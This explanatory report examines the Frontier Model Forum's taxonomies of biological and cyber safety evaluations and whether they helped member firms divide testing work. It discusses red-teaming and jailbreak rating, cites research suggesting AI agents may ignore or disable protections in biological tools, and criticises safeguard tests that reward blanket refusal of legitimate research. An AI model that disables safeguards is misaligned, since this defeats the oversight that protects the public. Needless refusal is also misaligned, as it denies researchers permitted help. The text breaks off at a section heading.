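# The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomies of biosecurity and cybersecurity evaluations, and whether they divided the testing work

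## The Forum, its members and what a shared taxonomy could change

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It works on the safety of frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. It is mainly concerned with severe dangers to the public, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Each of the six large developers tests its own models for such abilities. The Forum published a taxonomy (a classification) of the biological tests in December 2024 and one of the cyber tests in February 2026.

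A shared taxonomy could let competing firms divide up expensive testing work. One firm might build a test of laboratory skill in virology while another builds a simulated company network to attack, and each would then use both. Or the firms might adopt the same terms but keep building much the same tests six times over. Most of the evidence on which of these happened comes from documents the firms wrote about themselves.

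### The Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2023), listed "advancing technical evaluations and benchmarks" among the Forum's first tasks, so common testing was an aim about seventeen months before the first taxonomy came out. The Frontier Model Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. Membership seems not to have changed since. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, named the same six firms to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 (full testimony in Meserole (2026), *The AI Security Landscape*). The dated news items in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* showed no firm joining or leaving up to 10 September 2026.

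To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, it must also have a safety review process that could delay or suspend a release, support outside evaluations, take part in the Forum's workshops and pay towards its safety work for at least three years. None of these conditions requires a member to run a particular test, or to share a test or result with another member.

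Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees and run it through an operating board made up of their representatives, according to its *Our mission*. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations, and says that it does not lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, questioned that claim when the Forum started. He told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying, and he expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously while using its expertise.

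The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It divides the Forum's day-to-day work into four workstreams, which cover biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems themselves and the safety policies that developers publish. By March 2026, the Forum's website menu also listed a fifth workstream, on nuclear risks.

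The Forum's operating revenue was only $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Programmes took 55 percent of spending in one of those years and 61 percent in the other, so even if the Forum spent all its revenue, it had less than $2 million a year for programmes. (The AI Safety Fund, which has $12 million for outside researchers, has other donors as well.) That budget pays for meetings, working groups and documents, but it would cover little of the cost of testing every new model from six companies, so any division of the testing work has to happen among the firms themselves.

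Three of the members apparently want a body that does more. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, though her outlet had not verified the story independently. A Chinese-language account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the new body would have more power to act than the Forum and might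 take a direct part in testing, although the working group had not settled that point. It also includes a sceptic who had worked with the Forum and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to answer public worry.

Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and the plan could still fail. But the plan would be slightly odd if the Forum already organised the firms' testing.

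### What the firms test, and where they report it

A safety evaluation is a structured test of a model's potentially harmful abilities, or of the protections around them. One example is Cybench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to compare models) in which a model must find and exploit security flaws on its own. Meserole told the subcommittee that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every Cybench task.

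That result comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic dated 7 April 2026. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, and it includes the model's safety tests. Benchmarks are only one kind of entry. Firms also run red-team exercises, in which experts act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from a model, and some pay for controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources. Meserole thinks no single method captures what a model can do in cyber operations, which is one reason testing is getting more expensive.

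A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities call for further tests or stronger protections; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such a policy. All six members of the Forum have one and name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

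A framework contains capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous ability at which the firm must act. For instance, a firm might promise extra protections once a model could guide someone with ordinary biology training through making a known pathogen. The evaluations are largely meant to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, and therefore which protections the firm must have in place.

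### Five possible effects, and their signs

A taxonomy sorts tests into cells, each combining one method with one subject, such as a benchmark of scientific reasoning. If several firms adopt the same cells, five things could follow, and each would leave different public evidence.

| Possible effect | What the firms would do | Public sign |
|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Describe their tests in the same terms | Several firms use the taxonomy's terms in their system cards |
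| Shared tests | Run one test, each on its own models | Several firms report scores on the same named test |
| Joint studies | Put models from several firms through one study | One publication gives results for more than one firm's models |
| Divided design | Build tests for different cells and hand them over | A firm reports a test and credits another member with building it |
| Reliance | Omit a test and use another firm's result | A firm cites another's result as its reason for not testing |

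Only divided design and reliance count as a division of labour, in which firms take different parts of the work and use each other's output. Adopting a common vocabulary takes little effort and doesn't require a firm to change any of its tests.

Signs that firms shared tests or ran joint studies can mislead. Anyone can run a public benchmark, so the same one may appear in five firms' system cards even if no two of the firms have spoken to each other. A university or government institute can also compare several developers' models on its own initiative. Whether the firms worked together therefore depends on who built the test or started the study. A firm that uses an outside non-profit's test saves itself some work, but it hasn't divided that work with a competitor.

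### Why a score belongs to one model

Reliance is the hardest of the five to bring about, because a test result describes one model in one set-up. Meserole separates an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) into the underlying model, the harness (the software built around it), the environment it runs in, and the outside tools it can call. He was discussing security, but changing any of these can also change a test score. So can the number of attempts testers allow and whether they leave the model's refusals on.

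Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, suggest how well one model's result predicts another's. Meserole put the leading models at the start of 2026 (Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4) at around 80 percent, so any two of those scores would have predicted the third fairly well. Anthropic then reported 93 percent for Mythos, its next big model. Its own score for Opus 4.6 would have been a poor guide to that result, let alone a competitor's score. Trends help (researchers had forecast 87 percent for early 2026), but a firm deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold needs to know about that model.

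Other parts of the work are much easier to share. A firm can give a competitor a finished test and a human baseline (people's scores on the same tasks), which stays the same whichever model is tested. It can also share threat research, the study of how real attackers operate, which helps test builders decide what to measure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that six firms want the same four tests, and that a test costs 10 units to build and 1 unit to run on one model. If every firm builds its own tests, the total is 6 × 4 × (10 + 1) = 264 units. If the firms build each test once and share it, the total is 4 × 10 for building plus 6 × 4 × 1 for running, or 64 units. In general, if *n* firms want the same *k* tests and each test costs *b* to build, sharing saves (*n* − 1) × *k* × *b*. Running the tests costs 24 units either way, and only reliance would reduce that.

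One argument against saving all 200 of those units is that if six firms use one flawed test, all six get the same wrong answer, whereas six separate tests might give different results. Tests also become less useful over time. Meserole warned that many public cyber benchmarks are close to saturation, where so many models score near the top that the results no longer distinguish them. Some duplication might therefore be worthwhile. Public documents rarely show whether a firm repeated a test on purpose, as a check, or because it had no access to anyone else's.

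### Measuring overlap

A simple measure helps in comparing what two firms report. Take the items that both firms use and divide by all the items that either firm uses:

overlap = (items both firms use) ÷ (items at least one of them uses)

The result, called the Jaccard index, runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. It depends heavily on what counts as an item. Here are two made-up firms and their cyber tests.

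| Ability | Firm A's test | Firm B's test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in software | Public Benchmark P | Public Benchmark P |
| Writing code to exploit the flaw | A-Exploit | B-Exploit |
| Moving through a network | A-Range | B-Range |
| Avoiding detection | A-Stealth | none |

The two firms share one of six different tests by name, an overlap of 1/6, or about 0.17, but they share three of the four abilities tested, an overlap of 0.75. The overlap is higher by ability because each firm paid for its own exploit test and its own practice network to measure the same two abilities. A reader who compared only the names would miss this duplication and conclude that the firms had tested different things.

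The overlap between two firms depends partly on how many tests each reports. If one reports twenty and another reports four, their overlap cannot exceed 4/20, or 0.2, even when all four appear on the longer list, so a firm that discloses a lot will tend to look unlike the others. The overlap also depends on how finely the tests are grouped. It is 1 if they all count as "cyber", and falls towards the figure for names as the abilities are divided more finely. The cells of the Forum's taxonomies are a reasonable middle level of detail, though using a taxonomy to measure its own effects is a bit awkward.

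The amount of overlap in named tests also doesn't show whether the firms divided the work. If they divided the design of tests, overlap should rise, because each firm shares its tests and all the firms run them. Overlap should fall if one firm drops a test because it relies on another firm's testing, but on paper that looks the same as a gap in the first firm's testing. Distinguishing these cases requires checking whom the firms credit and cite.

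### What a before-and-after comparison can prove

The natural way to look for an effect is to compare the firms' system cards from before and after each taxonomy. The cards show when a firm began to use a term and when a test first appeared or disappeared. They can also rule out some effects, since a test that a firm already ran in 2023 cannot have resulted from a document dated December 2024.

Proving that the taxonomy caused a later change is much harder. The Forum developed its biological taxonomy through regular working-group meetings of internal and external experts, so the document may record what members already did. The Forum also published a general taxonomy of safety evaluations on the same day. In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to share information, and in May the Forum published a brief on biological thresholds. Models were also improving, and firms would have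 had to replace saturated benchmarks even if no one had classified them. The cyber taxonomy dates from 13 February 2026, which leaves less than eight months in which to look for later changes.

Developers outside the Forum could serve as a rough control group. METR's list includes several, among them Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. If their reports changed in the same way as the members' reports, the Forum would seem less likely to have caused the change. The comparison is imperfect because the taxonomies are public and non-members can read them too.

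Some information about testing never reaches a system card. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers for information about biological tests: some for the public, some for trusted experts only, and some that a firm should keep private. A test missing from a card may therefore have been run but not reported, and two firms could exchange results without any outsider knowing. The strongest public evidence of divided work would be a system card stating that the firm used a test because another member had built it for that cell, or skipped one because another member's result was good enough. The absence of such statements is weaker evidence, though it counts for more when the cards are long and describe other tests in detail.

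## The December 2024 taxonomy of biological evaluations

On 20 December 2024 the Forum published two issue briefs, each a short classification of safety tests. One covers the tests a firm runs on any model before release, and the other covers biological tests. A full description of a biological test requires both briefs, because each has a dimension that the other lacks.

### Method and objective in the general brief

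The Frontier Model Forum's general brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, sorts tests by method and by objective. The methods are benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled trials.

The objective is what the testers want to find out. The Forum gives three examples.

| Objective | Timing | Tools | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal capability | After instruction fine-tuning, before safeguards | Anything that fits the threat, including further training | Find the upper limit of the danger and the safeguards it calls for |
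| Safeguard | After safeguards, and again after major changes | Mainly prompt engineering | Decide on release and on further safeguards |
| Uplift | None given | Usually a controlled trial | Measure how much the model helps people do something harmful |

The Forum recommends measuring a model's maximal capability after instruction fine-tuning, the training that makes it follow requests, because models are typically at their strongest then. Testers can train the model further, improve their prompts or build scaffolding, software that helps the model plan and use tools. They should also have a particular attacker in mind, because a firm that assumed an attacker with unlimited resources would learn little about the threats it actually faces. The attacker might be someone abusing ordinary paid access, or someone who has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but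 lacks the computing power or data to retrain it much.

A safeguard evaluation measures what harmful ability remains once the protections are on. Firms should repeat the evaluation if they change the training data or safeguards, fine-tune the model again, give it a new tool or build it into a larger system. Some of these evaluations test for any trick that gets past all the protections, whatever the subject. Others cover one subject, for example by checking whether the model still gives out dangerous biological information. Safeguard evaluations are more likely to be automated than tests of maximal capability, which makes them easier to repeat.

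The Forum's own comparison table has no column for uplift, so the brief gives no point in development at which a firm should run a trial. The calculation itself is simple:

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 14 of 40 people succeed at a laboratory task with a model and 10 of 40 succeed with only a web search. The uplift is 35 − 25 = 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −10 to +30 points, so the model could have made people worse at the task. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 16 points. Because trials need so many people, they cost far more than benchmarks, and firms have more to gain from sharing them.

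### Four domains and six steps

The Frontier Model Forum's biological brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, keeps the three methods but replaces the objective with a domain, roughly the kind of ability being tested.

| Domain | What a test in it measures |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Whether the model knows general facts and concepts, including biological ones |
| Scientific reasoning | Whether it can do multi-step research work, such as reviewing literature or reading a graph |
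| Hazardous biological knowledge | Whether it can supply the specialised knowledge needed for a step in creating a biological threat |
| Automated processes | Whether it can carry out biological research or a step towards a weapon by itself |

Hazardous knowledge includes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists use when an experiment goes wrong. Tests of how well a model explains a procedure to a person belong under hazardous knowledge, while tests of whether it can run the procedure itself, through software or laboratory robots, belong under automated processes.

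The Forum splits hazardous knowledge into six steps: ideation, design of an agent, acquisition of materials, build, release, and amplify, which means making the effects worse. The last step is slightly odd because the Forum's example is a manipulation campaign that increases the social damage of an attack, and a model's help with that would not require knowledge of biology.

Three methods and four domains give 12 cells. Counting each of the six steps separately gives nine domains and 27 cells, or 54 if each cell is tested both with and without safeguards. Not all of them would be worth filling. For example, a controlled trial makes little sense for an automated process that needs no human participant. Even so, a grid of 27 cells would be detailed enough for six firms to see where they have many tests and where they have none.

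The Forum didn't draw a grid of methods against domains. An appendix to the brief lists published evaluations by method but not by domain, so a reader can't use it to find the combinations that have no published evaluations.

### Classifying real tests

LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, measures performance on practical biology research tasks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. This makes it easy to classify by method as a benchmark, mostly of scientific reasoning.

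The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is more closely related to dangerous knowledge. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes it as containing 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity. In a novice laboratory trial, beginners attempt technical tasks with or without an AI model under controlled conditions.

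| | LAB-Bench | WMDP biosecurity questions | Novice laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Benchmark | Benchmark | Controlled trial |
| Domain | Mostly scientific reasoning | Hazardous biological knowledge | Probably hazardous biological knowledge |
| Objective | Depends on the run | Depends on the run | Uplift |

The trial only "probably" belongs in the hazardous knowledge domain because the Forum defines all four domains by what a model knows or does, while a trial measures what people do. The participants may also work on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. If they use the model with its safeguards on, the trial is also a safeguard evaluation.

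The two benchmarks have no fixed objective. A firm that runs WMDP on a model before adding safeguards is measuring maximal capability, while a firm that runs the same questions on the finished product is measuring the safeguards. A firm can share a test's questions, method and domain with a competitor, but each firm chooses the objective when it runs the test, so the WMDP scores in two system cards may measure different things.

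By April 2025 the Forum was also using another classification. *Frontier Capability Assessments* sorts assessments by the argument they support:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an earlier one that the firm already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on LAB-Bench and similar tests, the firm can infer that it is no more dangerous.
- A bottleneck assessment tests an ability that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory skill. If the model can't supply it, the obstacle remains.
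- A threat simulation assessment has people or models attempt a long stretch of a realistic scenario, with safe substitutes for the harmful parts.

This is arguably more useful to a firm deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it connects a score to a conclusion. But it doesn't match the December categories exactly. A novice trial could be a bottleneck assessment or a threat simulation, depending on how much of the scenario it covers, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the line between them isn't always precise.

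### Three meanings of a safeguard evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum treats a safeguard evaluation as an objective in its general brief, but uses the term in two other ways in its biological brief. Under methods, it is a kind of benchmark, such as one that counts how often a model refuses harmful questions. Under domains, it is a label that testers can add to a test in any domain if they run the test after safeguards are in place. The biological brief also describes red-team exercises as a way to check safeguards, without calling them safeguard evaluations.

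For example, three hypothetical firms might test their safeguards in different ways. Firm A sends its model 1,000 harmful biological questions and reports 980 refusals. Firm B runs a test of hazardous knowledge with the safeguards on and reports that the score fell from 70 percent to 5 percent. Firm C has experts spend a week trying to get around the safeguards, and two of them succeed. All three firms could call this a biological safeguard evaluation, but none of the results could replace another.

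Uplift has a milder version of the same problem. It is an objective in the general brief, whereas the biological brief mentions uplift studies only as a common use of controlled studies. The Forum doesn't use the term "maximal capability" in the biological brief, but it describes the same practice there, with firms running most tests after the main training but before adding protections. The names of the methods also differ slightly ("controlled trials" in one brief and "controlled studies" in the other), which is a bit unfortunate because both briefs were meant to settle terminology.

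The categories can still be useful, since a test can reasonably have several properties. But a competitor could not tell what a firm had tested unless the firm reported the method, the domain and the state of the safeguards.

### Where the terms came from

The Forum took many of these terms from earlier work. In a footnote on the six steps, it credits an OpenAI report that divides the process into five similar steps, along with figures from the WMDP paper and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The think tank's report is probably *Understanding AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*, which Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose published in October 2023 and which the Forum cites by name in a later brief.

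The Frontier Model Forum's general brief also draws on earlier work. For maximal capability, it refers to *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, and it takes its definition of red-teaming from the October 2023 US executive order on AI. OpenAI and Google are both members of the Forum, so part of the taxonomy repeated its members' own work.

The three methods were also already standard at the Forum. On 3 December 2024, 17 days before the briefs came out, the Forum answered a US government request for information about biological and chemical AI models. Its response, *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), repeatedly recommends benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. The steps in making a threat were less settled, since the comment lists design, build, test and release, while the brief lists six steps that do not include "test".

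Given this history, a firm that wrote about red-teaming or uplift in 2025 may have been using words it already knew, so those terms are weak evidence that it had read the brief. The names of the four domains would be better evidence. The footnote covers only the six steps, and the brief credits nobody for "hazardous biological knowledge evaluations" or "automated processes evaluations". Two firms would also be unlikely to come up with such awkward phrases independently, so a system card that used them as headings would be a fairly clear sign that its writers had read the brief.

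The Forum's definitions reached at least one group of test builders. Ackerman and colleagues quote its definition of a benchmark word for word. But the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages, paid for their project, so the quotation isn't strong evidence that the vocabulary spread on its merits.

### The promised map of gaps

The Frontier Model Forum wrote the biological brief to "document and build a preliminary consensus" about these evaluations, which meant recording existing practice and might also mean changing it. The change was supposed to come from a further step, in which the Forum said it would map specific threat models onto the taxonomy to help identify gaps in current methods.

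A threat model describes who might attack, by what route and with what help from an AI model. To make the map, the Forum would take one threat model, list the abilities the attacker would need and match the available tests to each one. An ability with no good test would be a gap.

Ackerman and colleagues give an example of the information a total score can leave out. Two models answer 100 biosecurity questions, sorted into ten groups of ten. One gets four right in every group and scores 40. The other gets every question right in five groups and none in the rest, and scores 50. The higher-scoring model isn't necessarily more dangerous, because that depends on which groups matter for the threat. Six firms that compared only their totals could all miss the same weak spot.

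The Forum doesn't seem to have published the map. It wasn't on the Forum's publication list on 10 September 2026, almost 21 months after the Forum promised it. The biological work described in the Forum's annual report for 2024 and 2025 doesn't include a map either, although the report says the working group discussed threat models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published in May 2025, concerns one broad threat, in which a model gives significant help to people with limited scientific training. The Forum lists five abilities that would suggest a model had reached the threshold: generating or assessing ideas for a threat, helping to acquire materials, helping with design and formulation, helping with release, and doing biological research autonomously. An appendix matches evaluation methods to abilities, recommending benchmarks for autonomous research, expert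 red-teaming for ideas, and uplift studies for help with acquisition or release.

This is about half of the promised map. A firm can learn from it which kind of test suits which ability, but not whether a good test of that kind exists. None of the five abilities corresponds to the "amplify" step from December, and the Forum doesn't explain why.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in June 2025, explains how developers build threat models but leaves evaluation methods to separate reports. It calls threat modelling a distributed effort among developers, independent researchers and subject experts. In context, this describes work that many people were already doing in parallel, without agreeing who would do which part.

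In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a companion taxonomy of safeguards, the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, which marks the techniques that appear in its members' frontier AI frameworks. All six frameworks include training models to refuse dangerous requests and automatically monitoring inputs and outputs. Some include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, while secretly slowing down a suspicious user is still only a proposal. These marks show where the firms' stated plans agree and differ, but not how well any firm carries out a technique. The Forum could presumably have marked its biological tests in the same way, but it hasn't published anything of the kind.

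The most detailed public breakdown of a biological threat came from outside the Forum. Ackerman and colleagues divided a generic bacterial attack into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks, with advice from ten specialists. Specialists and non-specialists then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, which the researchers cut to 1,361. Each question belongs to one task, so a tester can see how well a set of questions covers each part of the threat. Only 30 of the questions fall under attack enhancement, the category closest to the Forum's "amplify", compared with 279 under acquisition.

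The researchers included planning and avoiding detection, which they thought earlier benchmarks had neglected. They wanted questions suited to unskilled attackers as well as experts. But their map covers only bacteria and doesn't use the Forum's cells. They restricted the full task list to vetted users because it could guide an attacker.

A similar worry may explain the missing map. According to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, it releases material on AI and biological threats only after experts have carefully reviewed it. A list of dangerous abilities that six large developers can't test well would be sensitive, and the firms may have a private version. But the Forum hasn't given this as a reason, and it might just as well have moved on to other work.

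### No assigned work

Neither brief assigns testing to particular firms or proposes that anyone do so. The biological brief mentions member firms as creators of existing tests. The Forum doesn't suggest that Google should build one kind of test and OpenAI another, or that a firm could skip a test because a competitor has already run it. It sets tasks only for itself: the map of gaps and, in the general brief, further guidance on subjects such as the depth and frequency of testing.

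The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to the idea of sharing in the conclusion of the general brief, where it expects a common understanding of evaluations to make it easier for people to learn from early efforts and build on them. That fits shared tests quite well, but it also fits a firm reading a competitor's system card and building its own version of the tests.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* goes a little further for threat simulations, the most expensive tests. It says they may not be feasible for every model, and suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from AI in general and then applying the result to representative models. One trial could then inform decisions about several models, perhaps from several firms. The Forum doesn't say who would run or pay for the trial.

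A taxonomy doesn't show which evaluations to build next. If the paper had also listed the gaps, the firms would at least have had unclaimed work to divide.

### Agents and biological tools

The 2024 taxonomy covers tests of large language models, and the Frontier Model Forum expected that later tests might not fit it. On 31 July 2026, the Forum published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief on one area where the taxonomy now fits poorly.

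A biological tool here is an AI system trained on biological data, for example to predict the effects of a genetic change or to design a protein. Using one often requires expertise in both biology and computing. The 2024 brief mentions these tools as something a language model might help a person use during the design step. An AI agent can do much more of this work itself, including choosing a tool, preparing its input, reading its output and trying again.

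The Forum sees two dangers in combining agents with these tools. Agents could help people who couldn't run the tools themselves, even without any advance in the underlying biology. They could also make worse harm possible by helping experts design or improve things that would otherwise be impractical.

There is some evidence that agents have lowered the barrier. RAND, a US research institute, thinks they may make the expertise that the tools require less of an obstacle, and the Forum cites a RAND study of June 2026 as evidence that agents can already make a start on selecting and operating several tools. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have already made computational biology more accessible, because a researcher can describe a goal and leave most of the programming to the agent. The non-profit SecureBio built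 a benchmark called ABLE to test agents on protein design tools. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reported that agents used the tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a design process with many steps. So some of the barrier remained, at least with the models of 2025.

ABLE fits in the 2024 taxonomy as a benchmark of automated processes. But that label doesn't specify the tool, which can affect the score, and the number of possible set-ups grows quickly. With ten tools, there are 10 ways to give each model one tool and 45 ways to give it two. One firm could connect a tool so that agents can use it, and write tasks for it, on behalf of all six.

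Some of the abilities in the 2026 brief are harder to fit into the 2024 taxonomy. The Forum wants evaluations to cover whether an agent can reproduce a restricted tool from published papers, or restore abilities that a tool's makers removed for safety. It also cites RAND research suggesting that agents may ignore or disable the protections inside a tool. The 2024 safeguard evaluations measure the protections on the model or system under test, so they don't obviously cover an agent that defeats the protections on someone else's tool.

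The taxonomy also leaves out unnecessary refusals, though the 2026 brief doesn't mention them. People NTI interviewed suggested that safeguards on AI models often obstruct legitimate research. Both 2024 briefs define a safeguard evaluation by the harmful ability that remains with safeguards in place, so a model that refused every biology question could get a perfect result.

The Frontier Model Forum knew when it wrote the taxonomy that language models could be used with biological tools. In its comment of 3 December 2024, it asked for benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies of the two together, and noted that very little threat modelling existed. It probably left tests of this combination out of the taxonomy because there were few to classify. Nearly twenty months later, the 2026 brief still lists methods for testing models and tools together as future work.

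The Frontier Model Forum says no organisation can manage these risks alone, and calls for coordination among AI developers, makers of biological tools, governments, researchers and civil society. It adds that "some" frontier developers may be well placed to evaluate the combination, which is closer to a division of labour than anything in the 2024 briefs. But it doesn't say which developers it means, or whether the others could use their results.

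## The February 2026 taxonomy of cyber evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum published its taxonomy of cyber evaluations on 13 February 2026, almost fourteen months after its biological one. The taxonomy is the second section of *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, a technical report that also covers thresholds and safeguards. The Forum's publication list of 10 September 2026 shows no separate brief on cyber evaluations. A newer document, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, presents a way to rate tricks that get past a model's safeguards, and mentions methods for assessing dangerous cyber capabilities only as continuing work. The February taxonomy therefore still seems to be the Forum's only one for cyber evaluations.

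The cyber report draws on discussions among experts from the member firms. For the biological brief, the Frontier Model Forum also consulted a range of outside specialists. The cyber taxonomy therefore probably reflects the six firms' existing practice more closely than the biological one does, though it may also miss more of what they overlook.

### The methods and their weaknesses

The Frontier Model Forum again sorts tests by method and domain. It lists five methods and splits one of them, benchmarks, into three kinds.

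| Method | What it measures | Weaknesses the Forum admits |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise | Whether an AI agent can solve contained hacking puzzles, for example by finding a hidden string | Unequal tooling, public solutions, an unrealistically clear goal |
| Cyber range | Whether an agent can work through a simulated network over many steps | Unequal tooling, no defenders |
| Knowledge benchmark | Answers to multiple-choice and open questions about security | Contamination, saturation |
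| Capability benchmark | An agent's performance on practical tasks | Contamination, saturation |
| Safeguard evaluation | Responses to potentially harmful requests | None given with the method |
| Red-team exercise | What security experts can get from the model by probing it freely | None |
| Controlled trial | How people perform with the model, compared with a search engine or other tools | None |

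Unequal tooling is probably the most serious of these for firms that want to share tests. In a CTF exercise, the developer tries to find the most harm the model could do by giving it hacking tools, such as a command line or a library for writing exploits, and may also fine-tune it or rework its prompts. Each developer does this differently, which the Forum concedes makes results difficult to compare. For example, a model that solves 60 percent of a set of puzzles could be weaker than another firm's model that solves 45 percent (invented figures).

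A firm could share its tools along with its puzzles, but the receiving firm might prefer its own tools because they may elicit better performance from its model. The receiving firm could run the test twice, using the common tools for comparison and its own for the threshold decision. This would double the cost of running the test, but the test would only need to be built once.

Contamination means that a model has trained on material containing the answers. People post solutions to public CTF puzzles online, so a model may succeed by remembering one. Private tests stay uncontaminated for longer, but a test is harder to keep private when six firms have it.

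The AI security company Irregular writes in *FrontierCyber*, an account of its own new benchmark, that an older, saturated benchmark can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level or compare smaller models, even when it no longer shows how capable the strongest models are.

FrontierCyber is meant to avoid both problems. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), the model gets a goal and a starting point on a real system, such as a phone, a database or a live network. Irregular plants no flaws, so there is no ready-made solution to remember. But this also means nobody knows in advance how hard a target is, so testers have to estimate the difficulty and then check the estimate against the models' results. Real systems also change with each update, so Irregular ties every evaluation to a dated snapshot of the targets and scoring rules.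 Two firms that wanted to compare scores would have to use the same snapshot. Irregular spent six months building the benchmark, which gives some idea of how much work six firms would repeat if each built its own.

The targets in FrontierCyber keep built-in protections such as authentication and sandboxing (confining a program to a restricted area). These protections only partly make up for the other weakness of ranges, the lack of defenders. In a real company, someone might notice an intruder and disconnect the machine it was using. An agent in an undefended range doesn't face that risk, however conspicuous its actions are.

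Red-team exercises and controlled trials have limitations, despite the blanks for them in the table. In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum warned that setting up a realistic trial removes some of the obstacles an attacker would face, such as having to decide on a goal. The results of a red-team exercise depend on the testers' skill and imagination, so two teams could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

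For safeguard evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers include requests the model should refuse, requests that call for a cautious answer and requests it should simply fulfil. This improves on the biological taxonomy, under which a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. But testers grade each answer against their own organisation's policies, so the same answer could pass at one firm and fail at another, even if both used the same questions.

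The methods also overlap somewhat. Cybench, the set of hacking tasks that Claude Mythos Preview completed, appears in one of the report's tables as a benchmark and in another as both a CTF exercise and a cyber range. A count of how many firms run each method would therefore depend on which table was used.

### Six skills in one domain

The domain dimension is less developed. The Frontier Model Forum names one domain, "cyber operation assistance", which covers whether a model can help with cyber operations and how much it knows about attacking. Within it are six skills that evaluators currently test:

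- Reconnaissance is gathering information about a target, from public sources or from its network.
- Social engineering is deceiving people, for example by persuading someone to open a malicious attachment.
- Malicious code generation is writing programs that do harm, such as encrypting a victim's files.
- Vulnerability discovery and exploitation is finding flaws in software and making use of them.
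- Tool usage is operating common security software and scripts.
- Network operations is breaking into a network, moving between its machines, gaining more privileges and staying hidden.

The Forum offers these as examples, so the list may not be complete. The skills also overlap. An agent can hardly carry out network operations without using tools, and the Forum says a network test requires reconnaissance.

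Vulnerability discovery and exploitation is by far the broadest of the six skills, covering cryptography, digital forensics, flaws in how programs handle memory, and website security. The Forum notes that evaluators often test it with public capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. If one firm tested only cryptography and another tested only website security, a measure of overlap based on the six skills would count their work as duplication, even though they had tested none of the same knowledge.

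There is also a gap in testing network operations. Staying hidden is part of the skill, and ranges are the obvious way to test it, but the Forum says that agents in ranges face no defenders. A range can include security controls that raise an alarm, but if no one responds to it, it's hard to say whether the agent would have got away with the attack.

### Placing a range test in the taxonomy

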